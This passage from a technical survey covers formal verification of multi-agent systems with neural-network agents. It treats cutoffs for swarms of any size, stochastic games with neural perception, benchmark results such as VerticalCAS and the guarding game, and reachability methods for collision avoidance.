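Kouvaros explains in his overview that verifying a property for every number of agents is undecidable in general, even for agents without neural networks. Researchers therefore look for a cutoff, a number of agents such that a property holds at every size if it holds at every size up to that number. Some systems have no cutoff, but Kouvaros reports that these are often impractical systems in which the number of times a cycle can repeat depends on the exact number of agents. A cutoff always exists for agents without neural networks that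 all act at the same time. Kouvaros and Lomuscio used such methods to verify swarm algorithms for foraging and for gathering in one place, for any number of robots.

### One template, many copies

Kouvaros and colleagues applied this approach to neural interpreted systems in 2024. Their model consists of one agent template and an environment. Copying the template n times gives a system with n agents, all of which start in the same local state. Only the environment can have several initial states, possibly infinitely many.

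In these systems, an agent's next private state depends on its own local state and action, the environment's action, and the *set* of actions that the agents performed. In an ordinary NIS, it can also depend on who did what. If five agents guard a camp and two rest, the set is {guard, rest}, just as it would be if one guarded and six rested. An agent can therefore tell which actions occurred, but not who performed them or how many did. The agents' actions also affect the environment's next state only through this set.

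The paper's example is a guarding game, in which a colony needs at least one guard in every round. Each agent has a health between 0 and 4, starts at 3, and dies at 0. In the experiments, health changes as follows:

| Action | Change in health |
|---|---|
| Guard | −2 |
| Rest while someone guards | +1, up to 4 |
| Rest while nobody guards | −3 |

Each agent does best if another agent guards, but all agents suffer if they all rest. The network has two hidden layers of four ReLU units each. It receives the agent's health and estimates the value of guarding and of resting. Kouvaros and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in games between four copies of the same agent. The agent's percept is "volunteer", which lets it guard or rest, "rest only", which requires it to rest, or "expired", which means it does nothing.

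### Properties for every size

A property has to make sense for colonies of different sizes, so it begins with "for all agents v_1, …, v_m" and then says something about those m agents. Two operators describe runs:

- **EX^k φ**: φ holds at step k on at least one run.
- **AX^k φ**: φ holds at step k on every run.

EX^k φ and AX^k φ are the same as ⟪all⟫X^k φ and ⟦all⟧X^k φ, where "all" stands for all the agents and the environment. A formula may contain only one kind of operator, so it is either existential (E) or universal (A).

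The first question is whether the property holds in every system with at least m agents. The second is whether it has an *emergence threshold*, a number of agents at and above which it always holds. For example, a foraging swarm may need a minimum number of robots to work.

### One agent that stands for all the others

All agents are copies that start in the same state, so by symmetry whatever is true of one group of m agents is true of any other. Checking the formula for agents 1 to m is therefore enough.

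This step requires the variables to stand for different agents, but the paper's definition also allows two variables to stand for the same agent. In that case, the step can fail for existential formulas. For example, the guarding game has a run that leaves agent 1 alive and agent 2 dead, but no run that leaves the same agent both alive and dead. This problem does not affect the formulas in the experiments.

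The remaining agents matter only because their actions affect agents 1 to m, directly or through the environment. Kouvaros and colleagues replace them with a single *zero-one agent*, which records only whether each local state contains at least one agent. At each step, it picks a non-empty set of permitted actions for every occupied state, so agents in the same state can take the same action or different ones.

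In the first round of the guarding game, the zero-one agent has one occupied state, "health 3, volunteer", and so has three options. If agents 1 and 2 both rest, the outcomes are:

| What the others do | Health levels occupied by the others afterwards | Health of agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All guard | 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Some guard, some rest | 1 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| All rest | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The *abstract system* consists of agents 1 to m, the zero-one agent and the environment. To relate it to the real systems, Kouvaros and colleagues use simulation. One system simulates another for b steps if it can match every move of the other for that long, with the same facts true of agents 1 to m. They prove three results:

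1. **The abstract system simulates every real system with more than m agents.** Replacing the agents after the first m by the set of their local states changes nothing for the others, because nobody can count.
2. **Some real system simulates the abstract system for b steps.** It needs enough agents to split up whenever the zero-one agent does. If no local state permits more than a actions, a^b agents besides the first m are enough, since a group of a^b agents can split into a groups of a^(b−1), each of which can split again.
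3. **Every real system simulates all smaller ones with at least m agents.** Each additional agent can copy an existing one, which leaves the set of actions unchanged.

The second result means that every failure in the abstract system also occurs in some real system, so no failure is a false alarm. It relies on the step limit, because without one the zero-one agent could keep splitting for longer than any fixed number of agents can.

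### Procedures for universal and existential properties

For a universal property, Kouvaros and colleagues check the abstract system and the real system with m agents. The property holds for systems of every size if and only if both satisfy it. If the abstract system violates it, there is no emergence threshold.

For an existential property, the procedure first finds the smallest real system that simulates the abstract one for the required number of steps. If that system has n agents, the procedure then checks every size from m to n. If all these systems satisfy the property, it holds at every size. If the system with n agents satisfies the property, n is an emergence threshold, and otherwise there is none.

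Their third result allows shorter procedures. A larger system has all the runs of a smaller one, so a universal property that holds at one size also holds at every smaller size, and an existential property that holds at one size also holds at every larger size. This gives:

| | Universal property | Existential property |
|---|---|---|
| Does it hold at every size? | Check only the abstract system | Check only the system with m agents |
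| Does it have an emergence threshold? | Only if it holds at every size | Yes, if the abstract system satisfies it |
| Smallest threshold | m | The first size, counting up from m, that satisfies it |

In the model, ten robots can always behave like nine. So if a guarantee of the form "on every run, the swarm succeeds" fails for nine robots, it also fails for ten. Only possibilities, of the form "on some run, the swarm succeeds", can emerge as the swarm grows.

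### Results for the guarding game

Kouvaros and colleagues ran both kinds of check with VENMAS, the tool used for the two aircraft, on a PC with 16 GB of memory. They limited each check to one hour.

The existential property is that agents 1 and 2 can both be alive after k rounds. The table gives the times in seconds for real colonies, and a dash marks a timeout.

| Agents | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
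|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.46 | 5.49 | 61.47 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 133.28 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 3.41 | 17.74 | 95.83 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 17.58 | – | – |

Two agents can both survive two rounds but not three, four or five. With three agents, two of them can survive two, three, four or five rounds, so the emergence threshold is three for k = 3, 4 and 5.

This follows from the rules, whatever network the agents use. When one of two agents guards and the other rests, the pair loses one point of health in total. If they start with 3 each and take turns guarding, they have 1 and 4 after the first round and 2 and 2 after the second. In the third round, whoever guards dies, and if nobody guards, both die. If both guard in the first round, they are left with 1 each and cannot both survive the second.

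Three agents can take turns:

| Round | Guard | Health of A | Health of B | Health of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | C | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | C | 2 | 4 | 2 |

After round 5, everyone has the same health as after round 2, so the rotation can continue forever if agents volunteer at health 3 and 4. The paper does not list the network's outputs, but the result for two agents and k = 2 shows that agents volunteer at 4. If they also volunteer at 3, three agents are enough for any number of rounds.

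The paper's value of n for k = 2 appears to be wrong. It gives n = 2, meaning the colony of two simulates the abstract system for two rounds. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both guard in the first round while all the others rest. In the second round, agents 1 and 2 may both survive, if one of the others guards, or both die, if nobody does. No state that two agents alone can reach after one round allows both outcomes. This does not affect the verdicts, because by the third result a success with two or three agents carries over to every larger colony.

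Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, state that verification times grow exponentially with the number of agents. At k = 2, each additional agent multiplied the time by between 1.4 and 4.4. At k = 5, however, verification took 133 seconds with three agents and 4 seconds with four. Large colonies take a long time to verify because, as with the aircraft, checking whether some run succeeds requires a copy of the next state for every joint action, and six volunteers have 2^6 = 64 joint actions.

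The universal property is that agents 1 to m are alive after k rounds on every run. These are the times in seconds for the abstract system:

| m | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 3.60 | – | 16.90 | 20.59 | – |
| 3 | 1.75 | 16.03 | – | 42.74 | 2,196.70 | – |

The longest successful check took about 37 minutes and refuted the property. The property is false for every k because everyone may rest in the first round, which takes all of them from 3 to 0. The network does not affect this result, since the modeller sets the initial percept to "volunteer". The checks for k = 3 timed out, although those for k = 4 and k = 5 finished, and the paper does not explain why.

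Kouvaros and colleagues describe this property as "at least m agents are alive", but the formula requires every group of m agents to be alive on every run. It therefore holds only if no agent ever dies, whatever m is. Checking m = 1 would have given the same answer with fewer agents in the program. The logic cannot express "on every run, at least two agents survive", because different agents may survive on different runs.

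The experiment tests the zero-one abstraction more than it tests neural network verification. The network's only input is a health level with five possible values, so a five-entry table could replace the network. An ordinary model checker for finite systems could then have handled the game. Nobody appears to have tested the method on a template whose network receives real-valued input.

### What the assumptions cost

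The ban on counting is the most restrictive assumption. The model cannot describe a camp that needs two guards, a vote that needs a majority, or a bridge that holds at most three robots. It also cannot represent the two aircraft of VCAS[2], because their relative altitude depends on which pilot chose which acceleration. Agents can learn about each other only through the set of actions. Robots could perceive each other's positions only if the modeller included the position in the name of the action, and there are only finitely many actions.

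All agents also share one network, one protocol and one initial state. A modeller can allow finitely many starting points by adding an opening step in which each agent picks one, but cannot allow every point in a region this way. Since all agents must act at every step, the model does not cover robots that run at different speeds. Kouvaros and colleagues leave a version in which agents act one at a time to future work.

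Mixed formulas are excluded because they need not carry over to either larger or smaller systems. Existential properties carry over to larger systems and universal ones to smaller systems, but a formula such as "whatever happens in the first two rounds, agents 1 and 2 can still be alive two rounds later" combines the two. The splitting argument suggests that mixed formulas still have a cutoff. If two colonies both have at least a^b agents besides the first m, any split in one has a counterpart in the other for b steps, so the two should satisfy the same formulas of depth b. For the guarding game with m = 2 and five rounds, this gives 2 + 2^5 = 34 agents, far more than the six at which the solver timed out.

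The lack of strategic operators matters more for the questions asked here. As with the two pilots, neither "on some run" nor "on every run" expresses whether two agents can keep each other alive whatever the rest of the colony does. Verifying that a property holds on some run is also weak evidence that a colony will survive, because the three agents in the rotation need to guard in the right order and nothing in the model indicates whose turn it is.

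Kouvaros describes methods that lift several of these restrictions for agents without neural networks. These methods cover strategic formulas, agents with different roles, agents that join or leave during a run, and swarms with some faulty members. Kouvaros and colleagues plan to add strategic properties to the neural model, but no extension of it appears to have been published as of 2026.

### Later work on large teams

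Later work on systems with several neural agents has mostly kept the number of agents fixed. For example, *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* considers fixed-size teams of agents with memory. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* lists exponential growth with team size among the main obstacles, and notes that teams often need memory to coordinate.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, avoid the exponential growth by reasoning locally. Each agent reacts only to a limited number of nearby agents and has two functions that serve as a certificate. One shrinks over time and shows that the agent reaches its goal, while the other stays non-negative and shows that it never enters an unsafe region. Both guarantees hold without a time limit. They train these functions together with the controllers,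 then check the conditions one agent at a time with a neural network verifier. If the verifier finds a violation, they add points near it to the training data and repeat.

They also claim that verified certificates can be transferred from small systems to larger ones without being checked again. Their theorem, as stated, does not support this, because it requires mapping each agent of the new system to a distinct agent of the verified one with the same dynamics and the same neighbours. The new system therefore cannot have more agents than the verified one. They tested the method on teams of four robots and platoons of four vehicles. A proof for larger systems would need a weaker condition, such as that each agent's neighbourhood matches one the verifier has already covered.

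## Games with chance and neural perception

The mixed-integer methods can show that the agent on the frozen lake sometimes fails to reach its goal, but not how often. A group based mainly at the University of Oxford has developed a second approach to strategic questions about agents with neural perception, one that models chance and gives numerical answers. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) introduced the basic model in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*. In these games, the players act at the same time ("concurrent") and chance influences the next state ("stochastic").

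### The model

The game has two agents and an environment whose state is a list of real numbers. As in a NIS, each agent has a private state, a percept and a protocol. The cycle also runs in the same order. The model differs from a NIS in these respects:

- **Finite local states.** An agent has finitely many private states and percepts. Its network is a classifier, and the percept is the class with the highest score.
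- **Random transitions.** An agent's local state and the joint action determine a probability for each possible next private state. The environment is deterministic in the basic version, but it may also have finitely many random outcomes.
- **Access to other agents.** A network can use the private states of both agents as well as the environment's state.

*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), an overview from the same group, defines the game for any number of players.

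The running example is a parking game on a 4 × 4 square with two parking spots. A classifier assigns every position to one of 16 grid cells. At each step, a red and a blue vehicle can each move 0.5 up, down, left or right, or park if they appear to be at a spot. The red vehicle's private state is the spot it is heading for. If the blue vehicle appears to be closer to that spot and both are approaching it, the red vehicle switches to the other spot with probability 0.5.

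### What a player can guarantee

In a zero-sum game, one player tries to maximise the expected total reward and the other tries to minimise it. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by β^k, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the total finite even if play never ends. The value of the game is the highest expected total that the maximising player can guarantee against every strategy of the opponent.

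Players may also choose their actions at random. In the earlier climb-or-descend game, neither pilot can guarantee safety, but a pilot who tosses a coin is safe with probability 1/2, whatever the other does. If safety is worth 1 and a collision 0, the value of the game is 1/2.

In VCAS[2], where the pilots are the only source of uncertainty, the value of a state is the highest probability of being safe at step k that the ownship's pilot can guarantee from it. The bATL* formula ⟪own⟫X^k safe is true exactly when this value is 1, and ⟦int⟧X^k safe is true exactly when it is above 0. The second holds because, if every choice by the intruder has a good reply, a pilot who picks actions at random will sometimes pick the good replies. Both formulas therefore have the same truth values whether the guaranteed probability is 0.01 or 0.99.

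### Value iteration over regions

Value iteration starts with V = 0 in every state and improves V step by step. In each round, V(s) becomes the value of a one-step game with the payoffs

r(s, a) + β · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

Here a is the joint action, r is the reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′, each with probability p. Each player has finitely many actions, so the payoffs form a table and a linear program gives the value.

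There are infinitely many states, so the algorithm can't update them one at a time. The perception network makes it possible to group them. The inputs that a ReLU classifier assigns to the same class form finitely many regions with linear boundaries. The algorithm works with such regions instead of individual states:

1. Divide the state space into regions in which the percepts, private states and rewards are constant.
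2. Split each region further, so that for each joint action, all states in a piece move to the same regions of the previous round with the same probabilities.
3. Pick one state from each piece, solve its one-step game, and assign the result to the whole piece.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values hardly change.

Step 3 needs only one state per piece because all states in a piece have the same payoff table. This requires rewards that are constant on each region, so the exact distance between two vehicles cannot serve as a reward. The environment's motion must also be piecewise-linear and invertible so that the regions keep linear boundaries.

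In the parking game, suppose a vehicle's horizontal position is between 1 and 2, which is one cell. After a move to the left, it is between 0.5 and 1.5, which covers parts of two cells. The algorithm therefore splits the original cell at 1.5. Once every cell has been halved in both directions, each move of 0.5 takes one of the smaller cells exactly onto another, so no further splits are necessary. Yan and colleagues report that the final regions form an 8 × 8 grid for each vehicle. This makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 regions for each spot the red vehicle may be heading for.

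With β = 0.6, the run took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds, stopping when the values changed by less than 10^−6. The values could still be more than 10^−6 from the true ones, because the standard bound on the remaining error in discounted games is β/(1 − β) times the largest change, or 1.5 times for this β.

This run is weak evidence about neural perception because it used a linear classifier whose boundaries are the grid lines. Yan and colleagues also compute the regions of a network with one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units, but they did not use that network in this run. The network's boundaries are slanted and irregular, so shifting them by 0.5 would cut the regions in many more places.

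The rewards also depend on percepts. The red vehicle loses 1,000 if both vehicles appear to be in the same cell before it reaches its spot, so with a poor classifier, the value would reflect perceived crashes rather than real ones. Discounting makes later penalties count for less, so in one area where the red vehicle cannot avoid a crash, its computed strategy is to move away and crash later.

### Equilibria over a fixed number of steps

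Players' goals can overlap, as when two pilots both want to avoid a collision. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) give each player its own rewards and look for equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by departing from its recommended action. They require these conditions to hold from every point the game could reach, and look for the such equilibrium with the highest total expected reward.

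The method fixes one initial state and a number of steps, then builds a tree of everything that can happen within those steps. It runs the networks forward at each state in the tree, so they do not appear in the optimisation problem and can be of any type, including networks with smooth units.

Yan and colleagues show that backward induction, the obvious way to solve such a tree, can produce bad results overall. It starts at the last step and chooses the best equilibrium at each point on the way back. In their example, a late point in the game has one equilibrium that gives the players payoffs of 0 and 8, and another that gives them 5 and 2. Backward induction picks the first because its total is higher. But player 1, who would get 0 there, prefers to leave the path earlier for a payoff of 1, and player 2's payoff on that exit can be arbitrarily low. With the second equilibrium, player 1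 stays on the path and the total is 7.

A single nonlinear program can find the best equilibrium for the whole tree, but its size grows exponentially with the number of steps. Yan and colleagues therefore start from any equilibrium and optimise the strategies along one path through the tree, keeping the rest fixed. They repeat this with other paths, and each round produces another equilibrium whose total is at least as high.

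The first test is a parking game on a 5 × 4 grid, where the percepts give the exact positions and there is no neural network. With a bonus for visiting one cell, the path-by-path method found a Nash equilibrium with a total reward of −4.5. Backward induction returned the same plan as without the bonus, with a total reward of −5.0. For eight steps, the game has 386 states, and each method took less than five seconds.

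#### The two aircraft again

The second case study is VCAS[2], with the same 315-unit networks. Yan and colleagues built it on the code of VENMAS. They let pilots ignore an advisory by choosing acceleration 0, so each pilot has three options. Each pilot also has a level of trust in the system, from 1 to 4, which tends to rise after the pilot follows an advisory and fall after ignoring one, but stays the same with probability ε.

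The aircraft start 50 feet apart vertically and are moving apart at 10 ft/s, with two, three or four seconds until they lose horizontal separation. The table gives the times to build the tree and to solve it by backward induction.

| ε (ownship / intruder) | Steps | States | Building (s) | Solving, Nash / correlated (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 2 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.1 / 0.05 |
| 0 / 0 | 3 | 836 | 0.6 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
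| 0 / 0 | 4 | 6,997 | 36.6 | 8.0 / 1.8 |
| 0.1 / 0.2 | 2 | 251 | 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.07 |
| 0.1 / 0.2 | 3 | 3,174 | 4.4 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| 0.1 / 0.2 | 4 | 36,639 | 1,497 | 26.7 / 5.8 |

Building the tree takes most of the time. At four steps, the tree with chance is about five times as large as the one without, but takes about 40 times as long to build. The networks probably don't cause this slowdown, because the number of network evaluations grows only in proportion to the number of states.

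The final separations are 82, 123 and 199 feet for two, three and four seconds. Two pilots reach exactly 82 feet by accelerating apart at 3 ft/s², the strongest acceleration this model permits under "clear of conflict". The networks therefore seem to have given that advisory to aircraft 50 feet apart with two seconds left.

The 199 feet reflects the choice of rewards. The pilots earn rewards for separation and trust up to 200 feet, but above that they are only penalized for fuel use. They therefore have a reason to stop just short of 200 feet, and in the four-second equilibria they ignore some advisories.

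In a separate comparison, both pilots receive the altitude difference as their reward, and the aircraft reach safety in fewer steps than when the intruder tries to minimise it. Yan and colleagues conclude that a zero-sum analysis would miss this faster route to safety. However, when two players have the same rewards, the best equilibrium is the best joint plan. bATL* can express the existence of a safe joint plan as ⟪own, int⟫X^k safe, so the comparison shows the difference between cooperation and opposition, not a limit of the mixed-integer method. Equilibria add more when the players' interests only partly overlap.

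### A player that sees only through its network

In both papers, strategies may depend on the full state, as in bATL*. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) removes this assumption for a single agent. Its strategies must make the same choice after any two histories with the same observations and actions, so they are uniform strategies with memory.

*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos et al., 2023) extends this to two players with opposing goals. Player 1 observes the environment only through its network, while player 2 knows everything. If both had partial information, each would have to reason about the other's beliefs, including the other's beliefs about its own beliefs, without end. Here player 2 can work out what player 1 believes. A guarantee against a fully informed opponent also holds against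 one who knows less, so the assumption is cautious as well.

#### Beliefs

A belief is a probability distribution over the environment's possible states, given what player 1 has observed so far. Player 1 updates it after each step by Bayes' rule, which requires an assumption about the opponent's strategy.

In the number-line example, the agent is at −1 or 1, perceives |x| = 1 in both cases, and has one step to reach 0. Let p be the probability it assigns to x = 1. The action −1 succeeds with probability p and the action +1 with probability 1 − p, so the agent can succeed with probability at most max(p, 1 − p). At p = 1/2, this maximum is only 1/2, even though ⟪a⟫X home is true at both positions.

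The player remembers its observations, so the model also reflects what the player can learn. The earlier three-step plan, which starts with +1, therefore succeeds from both starting points, and the modeller does not need to add a record to the private state.

#### Closing in on the value

Computing the value for every possible belief is infeasible, so Yan and colleagues keep two bounds on it:

- **Lower bound.** This consists of functions that are constant on regions. Each gives what player 1 can guarantee from every state with some plan. The bound for a belief is the highest average of any of these functions under that belief. On the number line, the action −1 gives the function that is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, and its average is p.
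- **Upper bound.** This consists of known upper limits for finitely many beliefs. The value is a convex function of the belief, so between two beliefs it never rises above the straight line that connects their limits. On the number line, the value is 1 at p = 0 and at p = 1, so it is at most 1 at p = 1/2.

The algorithm improves both bounds at the current belief, then moves to a likely next belief where the bounds are still too far apart. At p = 1/2 on the number line, one update lowers the upper bound from 1 to 1/2, where it meets the lower bound. Yan and colleagues prove that if the game has a value, the algorithm always brings the gap between the bounds at the initial belief below any chosen ε > 0. In practice, they represent beliefs as finite lists of weighted points.

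#### Pursuer and evader, vehicle and pedestrian

In a pursuit-evasion game, the pursuer's network receives the pursuer's coordinates and outputs one of 3 × 3 cells. The pursuer knows neither its exact position nor the evader's cell. Yan and colleagues trained a precise network and a coarse one. In their simulations, the pursuer with the coarse network repeatedly misjudges its cell and makes wrong moves, which the evader exploits. The bATL* verdicts on the number line did not reflect such differences between networks.

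*HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) reports bounds on the value of a version of this game. With a reward of 100 for capture, a discount factor of 0.7 and a time limit of two hours, the bounds are 5.07 and 6.07. The value depends on both how likely a capture is and how soon it happens. A certain capture after eight steps would be worth 100 × 0.7^8 = 5.8, and a 12% chance of capture after two steps would be worth 5.9.

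The 2024 paper also shows how to play without storing a complete strategy. At each step, a player solves one linear program based on the bounds computed in advance. The pursuer updates its belief as if the evader moved at random. The evader may not move this way, but the guarantee holds for every state to which the belief gives a positive probability, and assuming random moves ensures that the true state is always among them. However, the belief may contain many states, which makes the linear programs large.

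In the other case study, a car approaches a pedestrian who may cross the road. The car's network receives the pedestrian's last two positions relative to the car and classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. Yan and colleagues trained the network on a public dataset of traffic videos, but its input is four coordinates, not images. The car chooses its acceleration, and the pedestrian has complete information. When the network detects early that the pedestrian intends to cross, the computed strategy avoids a crash. From one starting point where detection came late, they could not find a strategy that was always safe, though one may exist because the algorithm is approximate.

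### Comparison with the mixed-integer route

| | Mixed-integer check of a NIS | Games with full information | Games in which one player has partial information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is a formula true in every initial state? | What expected reward can a player guarantee, or what is the best equilibrium? | Between which bounds does the value lie for an initial belief? |
| Chance | None | Known probabilities | Known probabilities |
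| Strategies may use | The full state | The full state | Only its own observations, for player 1 |
| Longest reported run with a neural network | Five steps of VCAS[2] | Four steps of VCAS[2] | Unlimited steps with discounting, on 3 × 3 cells |

A NIS needs only a list of possible outcomes, whereas a stochastic game also needs a probability for each, so its result is only as reliable as those probabilities. In VCAS[2], Yan and colleagues set the values of ε by hand. A modeller who doesn't know the probabilities can let the opponent choose the outcome, which makes the analysis worst-case again.

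The games also discard the probabilities their classifiers compute for each class and use only the most likely class as the percept, whereas Gutierrez's Boolean games keep the network's confidence.

Yan and colleagues argue that running the networks outside the optimisation problem avoids the scaling difficulties of the mixed-integer method. It does avoid the difficulty of scaling with network size, but the tree covers only one initial state. The single mixed-integer program took 3.2 seconds to check ⟪own⟫X^4 safe for every initial altitude in a four-foot range near 50 feet, while building the four-step tree for exactly 50 feet took 36.6 seconds. The models and computers differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. The time to build the tree is more predictable, since there are nine joint actions per step from any initial state, whereas the mixed-integer program timed out on the same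 formula at 10 feet.

Unlike these two methods, value iteration over regions covers all initial states and an unlimited number of steps. But it has to compute the network's regions and repeatedly intersect them, and Yan and colleagues say this is why their method needs so much computation. They suggest merging neighbouring regions or sampling possible futures to reduce it.

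## How large the verified systems are and what a proof leaves out

The table below lists the largest published runs of the methods described so far. The "longest solved check" is the duration of the longest run in which a method gave an answer. Computers and time limits differ between rows, so the times are only roughly comparable. The last column is a judgement based on the reported results.

| Work | Agents | Units per network | Steps | Property | Longest solved check | Main cause of the limit |
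|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNSVerify, lunar lander (2019) | 1 | 64, recurrent | 5 | all runs | 8,649 s | binary variables, multiplied by repeated layers |
| Akintunde and colleagues, two aircraft (2020) | 2 | 315, nine networks each | 5 | strategic | 1,824 s | branching over actions |
| One aircraft, journal version (2021) | 1 | 100, nine networks | 10 | all runs | about 1 hour | binary variables |
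| Yan and colleagues, two aircraft (2022) | 2 | 315, nine networks each | 4 | equilibrium from one initial state | 1,524 s | branching over actions |
| Yan and colleagues, parking game (2022) | 2 | none (linear classifier) | no limit, discounted | value of a zero-sum game | 3,825 s | splitting into regions |
| Hosseini and Lomuscio, lunar lander (2023) | 1 | 64, recurrent | 10 | all runs | 2,241 s | binary variables |
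| Kouvaros and colleagues, guarding game (2024) | any number | 8 | 5 | all runs or some run | 2,197 s | branching over actions |
| *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, lunar lander (2025) | 1 | 64, recurrent | 10 | all runs | 553 s | loose bounds over time |
| The same paper, Simple Spread (2025) | 2 or 4 | 16, recurrent | up to 18 | nested temporal | shown only in a graph | binary variables |

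The longest check for two aircraft covered only three steps. The five-step checks took under ten seconds but succeeded at only two of the four starting altitudes. The table leaves out the Cart Pole proofs without a time limit because their reported figures conflict.

### Why the methods stop where they do

Branching over actions affects strategic properties most. In the program for ⟪own⟫X^k safe, the number of new states doubles with each step, so the 18,900 ReLU units for five steps would grow to about 21 billion for step 25, when the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

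The program for "the aircraft are safe at step 25 on every run" covers a single run, so it contains only 24 network evaluations per aircraft, or at least 15,120 units, plus binary variables for the pilots' choices. This makes it smaller than the program for what one pilot can achieve in five seconds. An engineer can get the same reduction in size by writing the ownship pilot's strategy into the protocol, because the strategic question then becomes a question about all runs.

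In other cases, the main obstacle is the binary variables for undecided ReLU units, whose number does not necessarily grow with the size of the program. Verifying ten steps of the lunar lander involves only 640 recurrent units, but the fastest method still took several minutes, far longer than the successful five-step aircraft checks.

The bounds loosen from step to step, so more units stay undecided. Suppose a point starts somewhere in a square of side 1 centred on the origin and turns 45 degrees around the origin at each step. The set of possible positions never grows. But interval arithmetic records only a range for each coordinate, so it replaces the turned square with the smallest upright square that contains it, which has side √2. Each further step enlarges the square by the same factor, so its side is 32 after ten steps and 1,024 after twenty.

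Linear bounds expressed in terms of the starting position avoid this error, because a turn is linear. But every undecided ReLU unit and every uncertain choice of advisory loosens them. In the lunar lander experiment, bounds alone did not decide any check after step three.

### What is possible for a single network

The size of the single networks that tools can verify has grown much faster. Kouvaros reports that in four years his group's verifier, VENUS, went from handling networks of a few thousand units to handling networks of millions. These include Boeing systems for detecting objects and assisting with landings.

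Researchers compare such tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. In 2025 there were 25 sets of problems, and seven tools completed the evaluation.

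The winner was α,β-CROWN, which computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits a problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It uses mixed-integer programs only for smaller networks, whereas VENMAS uses them throughout. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next competition, held in Lisbon, which kept the same standard file formats and again ran all tools on Amazon's cloud computers.

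These results don't extend to closed loops, because the competition's problems concern one pass through one network. A tool that solves all of them may still fail to verify a short run of a small closed-loop system. Two of the 2025 entrants, CORA and NNV, can also analyse networks that control physical systems, but the competition does not test this.

One could try to turn a closed loop into a competition problem by copying the network once per step, adding the physics as layers in between, and submitting the result as one large network. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) do something related for programmed rules in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. They convert logical rules into additions, subtractions and multiplications and attach these to the networks' outputs, so that a standard verifier can process the whole system. They used this to check a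 safety property of two six-layer networks on real driving images. Their system has no loop and no strategies.

With a loop, three difficulties remain:

- **Depth.** Each VerticalCAS network has seven hidden layers. Five steps involve four evaluations in a row, or 28 hidden layers, and 25 steps involve 168. Bounds loosen along the entire chain.
- **Input regions.** Competition problems on image robustness allow only tiny changes to each pixel, which leaves most units settled. In a loop, each evaluation receives whatever region the earlier steps produce, and that region may be large.
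- **Jumps.** A small change in altitude can change the advisory, and with it the acceleration and the next network. ReLU layers alone can't represent such a jump, so the verifier has to support additional operations.

### Over-approximating what a team can do

Some methods handle larger systems by giving up exactness. They compute regions that contain every state the system can reach, and possibly some that it can't. If no region contains a collision, the system is safe. If one does, the method does not show whether the system can actually reach it.

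*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) reports on an earlier method that works forwards from the agents' initial positions. The method gave meaningful bounds for several multi-agent systems but worked badly for agents trained to avoid collisions, especially when they were actually safe.

For example, one robot may follow another along a corridor, always exactly 1 metre behind. The leader may be anywhere between 0 and 3 metres from the door, so the follower is between −1 and 2. These ranges overlap, so a method that stores them separately has to report a possible collision, although the gap never changes. Such a method loses more information when the robots coordinate better.

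The 2024 paper therefore works backwards. Such methods generally start from the collisions and compute a region containing every state from which the agents' policies could lead to one in a single step, then do the same for two steps, three steps and so on. If none of the first k regions contains a starting state, no collision can happen within k steps. According to the paper, an earlier backward method could not handle several moving agents, and computing these regions in fixed, global coordinates is ineffective for collision avoidance. In the corridor, the gap between the robots is a better coordinate because it is always 1.

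Relative coordinates also limit how fast the verification problem grows with team size, provided that each pair of agents can be checked separately. Ten agents form only 45 pairs, while the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Checking pairs separately is harder to justify if an agent's reaction to a neighbour depends on a third agent. The region checked for each pair must then allow for every possible influence of the other agents.

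In this work, the networks fix the agents' actions, so the question is whether all runs are safe. Over-approximation could also prove some strategic properties. The modeller would fix a rule for the group Γ, compute regions that cover everything the other agents might do, and check that φ holds throughout the final region. If it does, Γ can bring about φ. If the rule uses only what each agent perceives, the strategy is also uniform, which bATL* does not guarantee. A failed check would not show that Γ cannot bring about φ, because the regions may be too large or another rule may work. None of the multi-agent work described here has tested this idea.

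### Language-model agents

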